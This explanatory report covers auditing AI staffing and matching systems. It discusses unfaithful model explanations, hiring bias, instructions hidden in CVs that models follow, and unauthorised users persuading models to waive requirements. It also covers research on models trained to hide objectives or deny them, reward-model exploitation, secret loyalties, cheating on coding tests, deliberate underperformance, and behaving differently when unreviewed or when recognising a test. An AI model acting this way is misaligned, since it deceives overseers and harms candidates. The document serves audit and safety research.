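A manager who asks the model why it chose Ines will get a fluent answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways such an answer can be wrong. An *incomplete* explanation omits something that influenced the choice, and an *unsound* one cites something that didn't.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for factors that affect a model's decisions but that the model usually leaves out of its explanations. A language model suggests features of a CV that might matter, such as fluency in Spanish. The software then produces two versions of many CVs, one with more of the feature and one with less, and asks the model under test whether to interview each candidate. The search reports a feature if it shifts decisions by more than chance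 would explain and the tested model cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

The search used 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions and found at least one such factor in each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women by up to 5 percentage points, GPT-4.1 favoured names associated with Black people by up to 3.4, and QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4. Effects of this size would change few decisions when one candidate is clearly better, but they matter more among colleagues who have passed the same hiring process and have similar records.

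A model can also describe the same fact differently to fit its decision. In a loan test by Arcuschin and colleagues, two applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed identical debts. A manager who read only one of these answers would have no reason to doubt it.

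Pressure from inside the company can also affect the reasons. Roy and colleagues had a user without the necessary authority tell four models to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist a candidate. With no rules about who could change what, the models complied 65% of the time. Stating each user's permissions in the prompt cut this to 6%, and marking the user's words as a request lowered it further.

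The team then looked at 2,191 cases in which someone had tried to reverse the model's decision, either through a request or through text hidden in the CV. The attempt succeeded in 93 cases, and in all of them the model's justification contained a new error or contradiction, such as recording an unmet requirement as met. Of the 2,098 cases in which the decision stayed the same, only 8 had new problems.

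If the head of archive persuades the assistant to waive a requirement for Tomas, the file may state that he meets it. Anyone who reviews the assignment later would then see no sign of a favour. Roy and colleagues recommend recording authorised exceptions separately from the assessment of qualifications.

### Letting the model score and a rule assign

A company could use the model to read records without letting it decide who goes where. The model would score one engineer for one project at a time, and an explicit rule such as Kuhn's method would use the scores to assign engineers to projects.

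Having the model score each person separately avoids the order effects that can arise when it compares people directly. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested were more likely to choose the stronger of two CVs when it came second. When the stronger CV came first, two of the models chose the weaker one more often.

The rule also gives the same result for the same scores, and it considers all the placements together. If Ines asks why she is in archive, the company can show her that every other assignment has a lower total. A manager can no longer get her just by persuading the model to put her first on a list.

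The scores can still be poor. In Roy and colleagues' tests, scores out of 100 reflected differences in qualifications better than a yes or no did. When the researchers removed three required skills from a software engineer's CV, MiniMax-M3 lowered the CV's average score from 72 to 59.5 but still shortlisted it every time. When they asked whether each required skill was present, models detected a skill's removal between 26% and 87% of the time. The rule can't enforce a requirement that the model wrongly marks as met.

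A score of 60 also means different things depending on which model gave it. The cut-off that best matched a model's yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models, so a company shouldn't mix scores from several models in one table. Even a single model may be inconsistent. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) notes that language models can give the same score to meaningfully different inputs and different scores to comparable ones.

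Some biases in the scores don't affect the assignment when everyone gets a place. Suppose a polished profile adds 0.15 to every score Tomas gets. If he and Ines both get a place, the total for every assignment rises by 0.15, so the best assignment stays the same. But if payments is the only opening, the bonus raises his score from 0.8 to 0.95, above Ines's 0.9, and he gets the job. A bias that varies between projects, such as lower scores for women on technical work, can change who goes where even when everyone gets a place.

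Employees can also try to influence their own scores. Roy and colleagues hid instructions to the model inside CVs, and three of the four models often followed them when the prompt had no protection. Warnings and special formatting made this much less frequent in two models, but Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to follow the hidden instructions. An explicit rule would treat the inflated score like any other.

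The company's wishes can enter the scores in a similar way. If the scoring prompt mentions that archive is short of people, the model may rate everyone a little higher for archive. This would work like the hidden bonus for analytics in the earlier example, except that no one would have typed a number. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, found a comparable effect in finance. They asked a model to rate the sentiment of company information, and in one version added a sentence saying that the ratings would help predict share prices. The added sentence shifted the ratings towards that goal, and the ratings predicted prices better for the period covered by the model's training data but not for later dates.

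The effect may be weaker in staffing, because the model may have drawn on what it had learned about those share prices, and it has no such knowledge of Ines's future at the company. It is still sensible to give the scoring model only the job description and the engineer's record, without mentioning which teams need people. Cao and colleagues found that adding instructions to the prompt did not fully remove the bias, and that incidental hints earlier in a conversation could also cause it.

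Separating the two steps doesn't stop the assistant from persuading employees. If the company uses deferred acceptance, employees rank the projects themselves, and many will ask the assistant for advice first. The match-score icons at the software company had little visible effect on workers' rankings, but an assistant can respond to each of Ines's doubts about the archive project. If it persuades her to rank that project first and she is assigned to it, the records will show that she got her first choice.

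## Inferring the objective from the assignments

An auditor who can enter data and see who gets assigned where can learn a lot about a matchmaker's objective without reading its formula or parameters. The auditor writes down the declared objective, works out which assignments it implies, changes one input at a time, and looks for results that the objective can't explain.

The operator can allow this by supplying a copy of the system for testing, though outsiders can sometimes do it without one. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) lists several ways to study a website from outside, including "sock puppet" audits, in which researchers' programs impersonate users. Inside a company, testers could use fictional employees in the same way.

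### Finding the point where the assignment switches

Suppose the company that employs Ana, Ben and Cai declares that it adds their wishes to the match score with a weight $w$ of 1. A first choice still earns 3 points, a second choice 2 and a last choice 1. The auditor varies only Ben's score for project X, which was 8, and calls it $b$.

The company's preferred assignment (Ana-Y, Ben-X, Cai-Z) now totals $16+b+6w$. The workers' preferred assignment (Ana-X, Ben-Y, Cai-Z) totals $18+9w$, whatever the value of $b$, because Ben isn't on X. None of the other four assignments can win. The two totals are equal when

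$$b=2+3w.$$

With the declared weight of 1, the system should choose the company's assignment when $b$ is above 5 and the workers' when $b$ is below 5. If the system follows a fixed rule, the auditor can find the value of $b$ at which it switches by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. Seven tests are enough to locate this value to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

Suppose the auditor finds the switch at 3.5. When $b$ is 4, for example, the system still puts Ben on X, although the workers' assignment should score higher, 27 to 26, so the declared objective must be wrong or incomplete.

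One explanation is that the true weight is 0.5, since $2+3\times0.5=3.5$. But the personnel records also flag Ana as likely to leave. The company may be deducting 1.5 points from any assignment that puts her on X, perhaps because the project would teach her skills that competitors want. With a weight of 1 and this penalty, the workers' assignment totals 25.5, and the switch again occurs at 3.5.

If $h$ is the size of the penalty, the switch comes at $b=2+3w-h$. A single measurement can't determine both $w$ and $h$, so the auditor removes the flag from Ana's record and repeats the test.

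| True objective | Switch with the flag | Switch without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1, as declared | 5 | 5 |
| Weight 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Weight 1, penalty of 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Weight 0.75, penalty of 0.75 | 3.5 | 4.25 |

If the switch moves to 5, the company is using the declared weight and treating Ana differently because of the flag. If it stays at 3.5, the flag has no effect here and the weight is probably too low.

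Even a move to 5 leaves some doubt about what the company is doing, because a bonus of 1.5 for keeping a flagged worker on Y would produce the same two results as a penalty for letting her join X. To tell these apart, the auditor can restore the flag and Ben's score of 8, make Ana ineligible for Y, and raise her score for Z. Ana moves to Z once that score passes 9.5 if there is a penalty on X, but stays on X even with a score of 10 if there is a bonus for Y.

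A language model may give different answers to the same question, which makes it harder to locate the point where it switches. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *EconEvals*, where they tested patience by asking models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, which they raised in small steps. They asked each question 20 times, with the options in reverse order half the time, then calculated which single cut-off best fitted the answers and how closely. GPT-5's answers fitted a cut-off equivalent to 4.9% annual interest, with a reliability score of 0.98 out of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's implied rate was 11.4%, but its reliability was only 0.80. An auditor could test each value of $b$ in the same way. An estimated switch at 3.5 would be less trustworthy if the answers were inconsistent between 2 and 5.

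### Working backwards from many assignments

*Inverse optimisation* is a systematic way to do this kind of reasoning. Ordinary optimisation finds the best decision for a given objective and limits. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) defines the inverse problem as starting with decisions and looking for an objective, or limits, that would make them at least approximately the best.

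There is usually more than one answer. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) writes the set of answers as

$$\Theta^{\text{inv}}(\hat x)=\{\theta : \hat x\in X^{\text{opt}}(\theta)\}.$$

Here $\hat x$ is the observed decision, $\theta$ stands for the unknown parts of the objective, and $X^{\text{opt}}(\theta)$ contains the best decisions for a given $\theta$. In the example, if the auditor sees only that the company's preferred assignment wins when $b$ is 8, any weight from −2 to 2 fits, so the auditor can't tell whether the company counts the workers' wishes for or against them.

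Each new observation rules out some weights. If the matchmaker picks the company's assignment when $b$ is 4 and the workers' when $b$ is 3, the weight must be between a third and two thirds, assuming that match scores and wishes are the only terms in the objective. If the objective could also include an unknown penalty on Ana, a weight of 1 fits too. Doubling every term would leave all the assignments unchanged, so the auditor can learn how much wishes count relative to match scores, but not the absolute numbers in the company's formula.

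Real assignments also contain errors and managers' overrides, so perhaps no objective explains all of them exactly. Some inference methods allow for this. *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (2018) uses many noisy decisions to estimate objectives or limits. *Learning to Match via Inverse Optimal Transport* (2018) uses observed matches to estimate the value that the matching procedure assigned to different pairings.

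An auditor can easily mistake a hidden limit for a hidden weight. Suppose the company uses the declared weight of 1 but forbids Ana from joining X. The system then keeps the company's preferred assignment until $b$ falls to 1, and then moves Ben to Z and Cai to X. An auditor who considers only different weights will find that only negative ones fit, and may accuse the company of deliberately frustrating its workers. *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (2025) describes methods that can recover limits as well as objectives, but the auditor still has to decide which kinds of limit to look for.

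### Comparing the result with each party's best

An auditor who can't identify a matchmaker's formula can still measure whom the matchmaker favours by working out the best assignment for each party and seeing which one the actual assignments are closer to. At the software company that Cowgill and colleagues studied, the average match score was 0.80 when the firm dictated assignments and 0.63 under deferred acceptance. A matchmaker that averaged 0.76 there would be about three quarters of the way from the deferred acceptance result to the one the executives preferred.

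Fish and colleagues used this approach to test 16 language models as managers. Each run had 30 rounds, and in every round the model assigned four workers to four tasks. Workers earned more for larger tasks, whatever their productivity, while the company earned most when its most productive workers got the largest tasks. They told the model to maximise revenue and minimise differences in total pay, without saying which mattered more. Equal pay would cost the company about 30% of its maximum revenue.

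The researchers plotted each result as a point $P$, with revenue on one axis and the gap between the best- and worst-paid worker on the other. They also plotted the assignment with the highest revenue, $P_{\text{rev}}$, and the one with the most equal pay, $P_{\text{eq}}$. The score is

$$\frac{(P_{\text{eq}}-P)\cdot(P_{\text{eq}}-P_{\text{rev}})}{\lVert P_{\text{eq}}-P_{\text{rev}}\rVert^2},$$

limited to the range from 0, for equal pay, to 1, for maximum revenue. It measures how far the result lies along the line between the two extremes.

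Fifteen of the models scored below 0.35, so they mostly chose equality. GPT-4.1 scored 0.00 and Claude 4.5 Opus 0.01. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 0.69. A company that switched between these models could therefore change its pay distribution considerably without changing its instructions.

A low score could also mean that a model prioritized revenue but was bad at raising it. To check, Fish and colleagues gave each model only one of the two goals at a time. All but Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved at least 90% on this test, so most models' scores do reflect how they balanced the goals. An auditor should also look at individual runs. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 0.19, but every run was either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so workers' pay depended heavily on which kind of run they got.

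The researchers advise using the scores to compare models, not to predict how any one model will behave in a different setting. The comparison covers only the parties the auditor thought of, so if an assignment is poor for both the company and the workers, the system may be incompetent or may be serving someone else, such as an influential manager.

### Paired profiles and larger experiments

In a *paired-profile test*, an auditor enters two records that differ in one detail and compares the results. Removing Ana's flag was such a test. The method works well when the auditor already suspects something, but testing one detail at a time can miss a factor that matters only in combination with others.

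A larger experiment can vary many details at once. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had 12 language models choose between five invented hotels. The software set each hotel's price, guest rating, position in the list and several other features randomly and independently, so the researchers could estimate the effect of one feature by averaging over the others. A top rating made a model 31.6 percentage points more likely to choose a hotel, and a high price made it 30.0 points less likely.

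The hotel study also converted effects into money. First place in the list was worth about $12 a night, even though the position carried no information about the hotel. An auditor of a staffing system could likewise add the "likely to leave" flag to randomly chosen profiles and calculate how many points of match score a worker loses because of it.

Asking the models for their reasons would have been less reliable. Baig and colleagues found that the features cited in the models' explanations only roughly matched the ones that influenced their choices. List position affected the choices, but the explanations didn't mention it, and they mentioned hotel chains more often than the chains' small effect justified.

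*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) examines a task closer to staffing. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on invented freelancer profiles that covered every combination of a set of features. The model gave strong and consistent weight to skills, experience and reputation on the platform. The study also checked whether the weights changed with the project, for example between remote and on-site work. Similarly, a company's hidden preference might apply only to its archive team, and an average over all projects could conceal it. The researchers suggest giving the same profiles to human recruiters, which would show whether a model's weights differ from those of the people it replaces.

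An auditor needs more decisions to detect a small effect than a large one. If a flag lowers a worker's chance of getting a project from 55% to 50%, the auditor needs about 1,600 independent decisions with the flag and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If the chance falls from 70% to 50%, about 90 of each are enough. The software company's market had only 318 workers, so its records could easily be too few to detect the smaller effect. With a test copy, an auditor can run thousands of invented cases. Baig and colleagues used 3,024 sets of hotels per model in their main experiment.

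More tests can't guarantee that the company will deploy the system the auditor tested. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a company that shows the auditor one model and deploys another, which gives the same answers only on the cases the auditor checked. A larger audit leaves less room for the models to differ but can never rule out the substitution. The auditor can make this harder by comparing real assignments after deployment with those the test copy produces.

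A language model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) asked models to classify the prompts from a hiring audit. Sonnet 5 identified all the undisguised prompts as fairness tests, 48% of the disguised ones and 10% of those that showed a single candidate. Gemini identified at least 96% of each kind. No model showed a difference between Black and white candidates that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The way the researchers asked the question and the order of the candidates affected the results about as much as demographic differences did.

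*FairFund-Bench* (2026) suggests that pairs of otherwise identical profiles are especially likely to trigger the answers that models learned in safety training. Less obvious prompts, closer to everyday use, may bring back biases that the training suppressed. An auditor should therefore hide the flag test among ordinary staffing requests with realistic differences between people.

### How a hidden objective can pass a bias test

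Some laws require employers to check hiring software for bias between groups, but a company can pass such a check and still have a hidden objective. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to join the analytics team. The records flag 20 people in each group as likely to leave, and the system secretly rejects all of them. It accepts half of everyone else. The acceptance rate is 40% for both men and women, so the system passes a test of *demographic parity*, which requires equal rates across groups, even though it rejected all 40 flagged people.

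The matchmaker would also pass a paired-profile test for gender. If the auditor changes Ana's gender and leaves the flag in place, the switch stays at 3.5, because the penalty is the same for men and women. A larger sample wouldn't change this, since the test varies gender and not the flag.

An auditor can also make the reverse mistake and infer a secret goal where there is none. If the system accepts fewer women, the cause might just be a biased score. The gap is evidence of unequal treatment or unequal effects, which may be serious in itself, but it doesn't establish the system's objective. To find the penalty on flagged workers, the auditor has to know that the flag exists, so it is useful to ask for a list of every field the system can read before testing starts.

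### When workers have only their own results

People affected by a matchmaker usually can't run tests on it, but they know what they asked for and what they got, and they can share this information with each other. Grigoryan and Möller's *Auditability in School Choice* works out how many applicants have to pool it to prove that a school system broke its own assignment rule.

The number of applicants needed to prove that the operator departed from its assignment rule depends on the rule. If applicants choose in a published order, two are always enough, because any departure gives someone a place that a person earlier in the order wanted and missed. The two can prove it by showing each other their rankings and results.

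Proving that the company departed from deferred acceptance can require information from every worker. Suppose Ben prefers X to Z, and all the other rankings stay as they were. When the workers propose, each should get their first choice, but the company swaps Ana and Ben to get the assignment it prefers, worth 24 points instead of 18. If Ana and Ben compare notes, they can't rule out an innocent explanation. Cai might have applied to X first and displaced Ana, who then displaced Ben from Y. Ben would then have moved to X and displaced Cai, who would have ended up on Z. Only Cai can tell them that this never happened. Any other pair of workers would have the same problem, because the missing worker's ranking could explain the result.

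A company that uses a rule letting workers rank honestly is therefore harder to hold accountable. However, *Credibility in school choice* (2026) finds that, under its assumptions, deferred acceptance is credible if every student can see the whole assignment, because an operator could then depart from it undetected only by making some students worse off and none better off. Such a departure might still suit a company, which has aims of its own.

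An auditor with all the records can reapply the declared rules. Chicago's school inspectors did this for the 2016–17 admission year. Their report, quoted in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2023), found that nearly 6,900 of more than 18,200 elementary admissions failed the audit. Some failures may have been paperwork errors, and many principals did not know all the rules. Others involved undeclared criteria. According to Education Week (2018), some schools rejected children with poor attendance records, and schools that were not supposed to be selective looked at test scores and grades.

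### What past assignments can show

Records can show whether an operator followed its rule, but it is harder to learn from them what a different rule would have achieved. Suppose the records of Ines's company show that engineers on the archive team get promoted sooner. The work may help their careers, or the company may have sent its strongest engineers there. *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) notes that conference logs contain outcomes only for the matches that took place.

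The same difficulty makes it hard to prove that a platform favours itself. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* points out that a marketplace may promote its own products to exclude competitors or because customers like them, and that the pattern of sales can look the same either way.

Randomised assignment helps because chance, and not anyone's judgement, decides between the possible matches. Conferences introduced it to make collusion less reliable, and Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, realised that it also allowed them to evaluate policies that no conference had tried. If policy $A$ produced the data, they estimate the average quality of reviews under another policy, $B$, as

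$$\hat\mu_B=\frac1N\sum_i Y_i\,Z_i\,\frac{P_B(i)}{P_A(i)}.$$

Here $i$ is a reviewer-paper pair, $N$ is the number of reviews, and $Y_i$ is the quality of the review. $Z_i$ is 1 if the pair was actually assigned and 0 otherwise. $P_A(i)$ and $P_B(i)$ are the probabilities of assigning the pair under policies A and B.

Suppose a lottery gave one reviewer a 62% chance of getting a paper and another a 38% chance, and the organisers want to know what would have happened if they had always chosen the second. The formula multiplies the review's quality by $1/0.38$, or about 2.6, if the second reviewer won the draw, and by 0 if the first did. The result is useless for a single paper, but over many such papers the extra weight on the second reviewers' reviews makes up for the ones they didn't get to write.

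The method needs *overlap*, meaning that any pair policy $B$ might choose must have had some chance of being chosen under policy $A$. Otherwise the formula divides by zero. Policies very different from the original often fail this requirement. Saveski and colleagues' most cautious way of handling the missing pairs was to assume that all the missing reviews had the lowest possible quality, then that they all had the highest, and report the range. They narrowed the range by assuming that a reviewer with a better text score, bid and subject match would write at least as good a review, which held in 76% to 80% of the comparisons they could check. Alternatively, they assumed that pairs with similar scores would produce reviews of similar quality.

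They studied two computer science venues, using reviewers' ratings of their own expertise on each paper as the measure of quality.

| | Privacy workshop, 2021 | AAAI, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 95 | 8,450 |
| Reviewers | 35 | 3,145 |
| Reviews per paper in the study | 3 | 1 |
| Highest chance for any pair | 50% | 52% |
| Scale for expertise | 1 to 4 | 0 to 5 |

The workshop gave equal weight to bids and text scores. Putting anywhere from 0 to 75% of the weight on text would have led to similar expertise, but putting 75% to 90% on text would have led to significantly higher expertise, even under the most cautious assumptions. Above 90%, the effect is unclear because too many of the assignments were impossible under the original lottery.

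AAAI weighted text scores against subject areas, then used bids to adjust the result. Giving text a low weight would have made assignments worse, but raising it above the actual 75% would have had no clear effect. More weight on positive bids might have increased expertise slightly. At both venues, the lottery reduced expertise very little. At the workshop, it lowered the total match score much more, so the match score overstated the harm.

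These differences might have looked small only because the method was too weak to detect larger ones. To check, Saveski and colleagues evaluated policies that deliberately chose the lowest-scoring pairs among those the lottery had allowed. Assuming that better scores mean better reviews, the estimate for AAAI was 3.34 for the bad policy and 3.48 for the good one, and their uncertainty ranges did not overlap. The method could therefore detect a difference of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, so the reasonable policies probably were similar. Organisers apparently have some freedom to follow reviewers' wishes without getting less expert reviews.

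Expertise is only one possible outcome, and reviewers rated their own. Saveski and colleagues mention that reviewers may be more willing to return if the organisers follow their bids, even if another assignment would produce slightly better reviews. An auditor could run the same calculation with authors' opinions of the reviews as $Y_i$ and might find that a different policy is best.

A company would also have trouble using the formula, which assumes that the quality of one match doesn't depend on the others. That is doubtful when people work in teams. The formula also requires the exact probabilities, which managers' later changes distort. Even the conference's published settings did not fully determine its probabilities, because several assignments could tie for the best total, and the researchers had to reconstruct how the software had broken the ties. A company that wants outsiders to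 be able to check its matchmaker should therefore record every probability, tie-break and override at the time.

Few employers will let a lottery decide who goes where, but they could use one just to choose among the best assignments when their totals are almost equal. Matches in a company are also much rarer than reviews at a conference, so the estimates would be less certain. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Matching Markets* (2025) reduces this problem by adding earlier signals, such as a first expression of interest, and its methods did better than existing ones on experimental data from a real job-matching platform. Ines's company could use applications as an early signal, but it would have to check that they lead to placements people are happy with.

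## Searching a model for an objective it conceals

An auditor who changes one input at a time, as with the flag on Ana's record, has to know which input to change. Suppose Ines's company buys a staffing model from a vendor. The vendor made it by *fine-tuning* a general language model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, here thousands of past placements. The model sends engineers to the analytics division somewhat more often than their records justify. The company has forty divisions, its personnel records have hundreds of fields, and nobody suspects analytics. Asking the model whether it favours anyone would be much quicker than testing each input.

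A model asked whether it has a concealed objective will probably say no, but so would an impartial model. Training can give a model a habit without teaching it to describe that habit, and further training can teach it to deny it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted unwanted behaviours in language models and then asked probing questions about them. Models that had learned a behaviour from example conversations disclosed it about 9% of the time, and models that had learned it from documents describing it disclosed it about 51% of the time. After the models were trained not to make such admissions, the rates fell to about 1% and 2%.

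An alignment audit therefore looks for evidence beyond the model's account of itself. Automated investigators, which are also language models, can hold many conversations with the model and follow up on odd answers. Auditors can search the training data for whatever taught the model its objective. They can also inspect its *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, for signs of ideas that the answer leaves out. If they have the model from before fine-tuning, they can compare the two versions to see what changed.

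### The auditing game of 2025

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, gave a model a secret objective and had four teams look for it. The objective was to exploit errors in *reward models*, which imitate human judges by scoring a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating any recipe that contains chocolate. They generated many fake articles and papers about these errors and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on them. This didn't make the model exploit the errors, so they trained it further, reinforcing it for exploiting 47 of them.

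The researchers trained the model on 47 of the 52 behaviours and held back the other five as a check. The behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly rate them highly, so a model that had only learned 47 separate habits would not be expected to show the other five. This model did show them, and it also exploited errors that the researchers introduced later. They concluded that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly. They also trained it never to admit this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

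The odd placements of a staffing model trained on managers' approval might likewise seem unrelated until someone noticed whom they pleased.

The four teams knew nothing about the objective or the training. Three of them received a representative sample of the training data, and the teams' access to the model also varied. After the teams had investigated freely, the organisers told each one about one of the 52 behaviours. The team then had to explain what caused it and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

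The teams found some clues by talking to the model. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe and explained that it added depth of flavour. Asked to rate its own sycophancy, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10. When auditors started its answer for it with private notes about what not to mention, it sometimes mentioned reward models. But the breakthrough came when teams found the fake articles in the training data. They could then read the list of errors, or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

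The best team found the articles after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, which separates a model's activations into many features that auditors interpret by looking at the texts that activate them most. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and browsed the active features until one led to the articles. Marks and colleagues later found that searching the training data by meaning, using the same sentence as the query, worked equally well without examining the model's internals.

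Inspecting activations helped more when the auditor started from an odd answer. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, searching the data for similar text only turned up other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe concerned reward-model errors, and the researchers switched them on and off to confirm that they caused the model to add chocolate. An auditor who wants to know why a model sent Ines to a particular team also has a strange result and no idea what to search for.

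The articles made this game easier than a real audit, because a vendor's data is unlikely to include documents that explain what is wrong with its model. In a comment on the study, Marks suggests that the articles may have helped all the techniques. Given an empty prompt, the model wrote about reward-model errors 2.4% of the time, and he thinks the rate would have been close to zero if the articles had been part of its original training.

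*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes another game, in which auditors did much worse. They received five models, two of which had been made to underperform on certain tasks, and classified only one of the five correctly.

### Testing the tools on 56 models

A game with one model and four teams can't show which tools work best. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, through either example conversations or documents, and trained the model not to disclose the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

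Two of the behaviours resemble favouritism between divisions. Models with a *secret loyalty* subtly preferred Russia's interests when they discussed policy. Other models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally.

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model under test, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool. In the table, a helper is an additional language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool.

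| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

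Even the best tool failed in more than two runs out of five, and a successful run could still include nine wrong guesses. The researchers could pick out the right guess because they had planted the behaviour, but an auditor at Ines's company would have ten guesses and no known answer to check them against. Some of the other guesses could also describe real flaws, because Llama had quirks that the researchers hadn't planted.

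How a model had learned its behaviour mattered as much as the tool. For models trained on documents, continuing raw text with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time, even after the stronger secrecy training. For models trained on example conversations and then given the same secrecy training, success averaged 22.2% across the tools, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A staffing model fine-tuned on past placements has also learned from examples, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how hard it would be to audit.

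The favouritism towards Anthropic researchers shows how a tool can give an auditor an idea they lack. An investigator that only chatted with the model rarely found the favouritism, because the model treated it normally. Another tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model produced users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The investigator then tried the same introduction and saw the difference. With this tool and a helper, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one of the models with weaker secrecy training and 14 of 16 on the other. A staffing model might likewise treat requests from analytics differently, and an auditor who always wrote as the head of personnel would never see it.

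### Why good tools helped less than expected

Some tools produced clear evidence when the researchers tested them in isolation but helped the investigator little, partly because it often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where the investigator had the option of making the model continue raw text without a helper, it never used that option.

Other tools distracted the investigator. Petri's default scenarios mostly concern opportunities for sabotage. After reading the reports, the investigator probed the model about a third as often as without them, and half of those runs pursued ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. Altering a model's activations to make it more honest often led it to admit to misconduct it had not committed, and the investigator followed these false leads.

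The investigator also had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder gave the investigator a good clue, features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A person who knows the company, or a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and now old, might do better with the same clue. But neither is certain to, so a vendor can't show that its audit would have found a concealed objective just by listing the tools it used.

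### Comparing the model with its earlier version

Programmers often check the changes between two versions of a program instead of rereading all of it. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* applies the same idea to models. A comparison can reveal a change that the auditor didn't think to look for, and it leaves out whatever the two versions share.

Kocher and colleagues compare the scores that each version gives to every possible next word. For a word $v$ after a text $x$, the difference is

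$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{FT}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{B}}(x),$$

where $\ell^v_{\text{FT}}$ is the fine-tuned model's score and $\ell^v_{\text{B}}$ is the score from the *base model*, the version before fine-tuning. Their method runs both models on ordinary web text, notes which words gained most at each point, and lists the words that come up most often. A model fine-tuned on articles about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in a text about something else.

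On models with hidden biases, a single pass of the software found words related to about a third of the biases, with no information about what to look for. It also found harmless traces, which an auditor has to recognise as harmless. For example, one model had learned false facts about cakes and computer code, and one group of words in its results was almost entirely in capitals because the training documents had headings in capitals.

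*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) tested two methods on the 56 AuditBench models. SVD rank truncation subtracts the base model's parameters from the fine-tuned model's and keeps only the strongest direction of change, where planted behaviour seems to be concentrated. It did substantially better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but hardly improved on the baseline for models trained on example conversations. Adversarial decoding exaggerates the differences between the two models' next-word scores, which reveals words the fine-tuned model would normally suppress. It performed as well as SVD rank truncation without needing access to parameters. It could also use a model with a safety prompt as the reference instead of the base model.

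An auditor may not need a method as technical as sparse autoencoders to compare two models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that an improved method based on a language model described the differences about as well.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) calls the base model the one model an auditor always has. That is true if the vendor started from an open-weight model and says which one. A vendor that fine-tuned another company's closed model may not itself have the base model's parameters.

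### Behaviours that nobody planted

The auditing game and AuditBench show that a model can keep a trained-in objective out of its answers and that auditors can sometimes find it anyway. They don't show how often auditors would find a preference that developed by accident, for example from years of managers' approvals. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that short, narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than behaviour that emerges more gradually. But an accidental preference might be easier to find in one respect, because nobody would have trained the model to deny it.

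Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, offer some evidence on unplanted behaviour. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small, random share of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the tendency should pick up the behaviour more easily under this restriction. They measure this with

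$$R=\frac{e(p)}{e(1)},$$

where $e(p)$ is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training with a share $p$ of the parameters free to change, and $e(1)$ is the same with all of them free.

The first test of the method used five pairs of models with planted behaviours. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions suggested that nobody would review the answer. Ten ways of tricking the models into revealing this behaviour produced the same results for both models in a pair. Restricted fine-tuning with $p=5\%$ told the two models apart in all five pairs.

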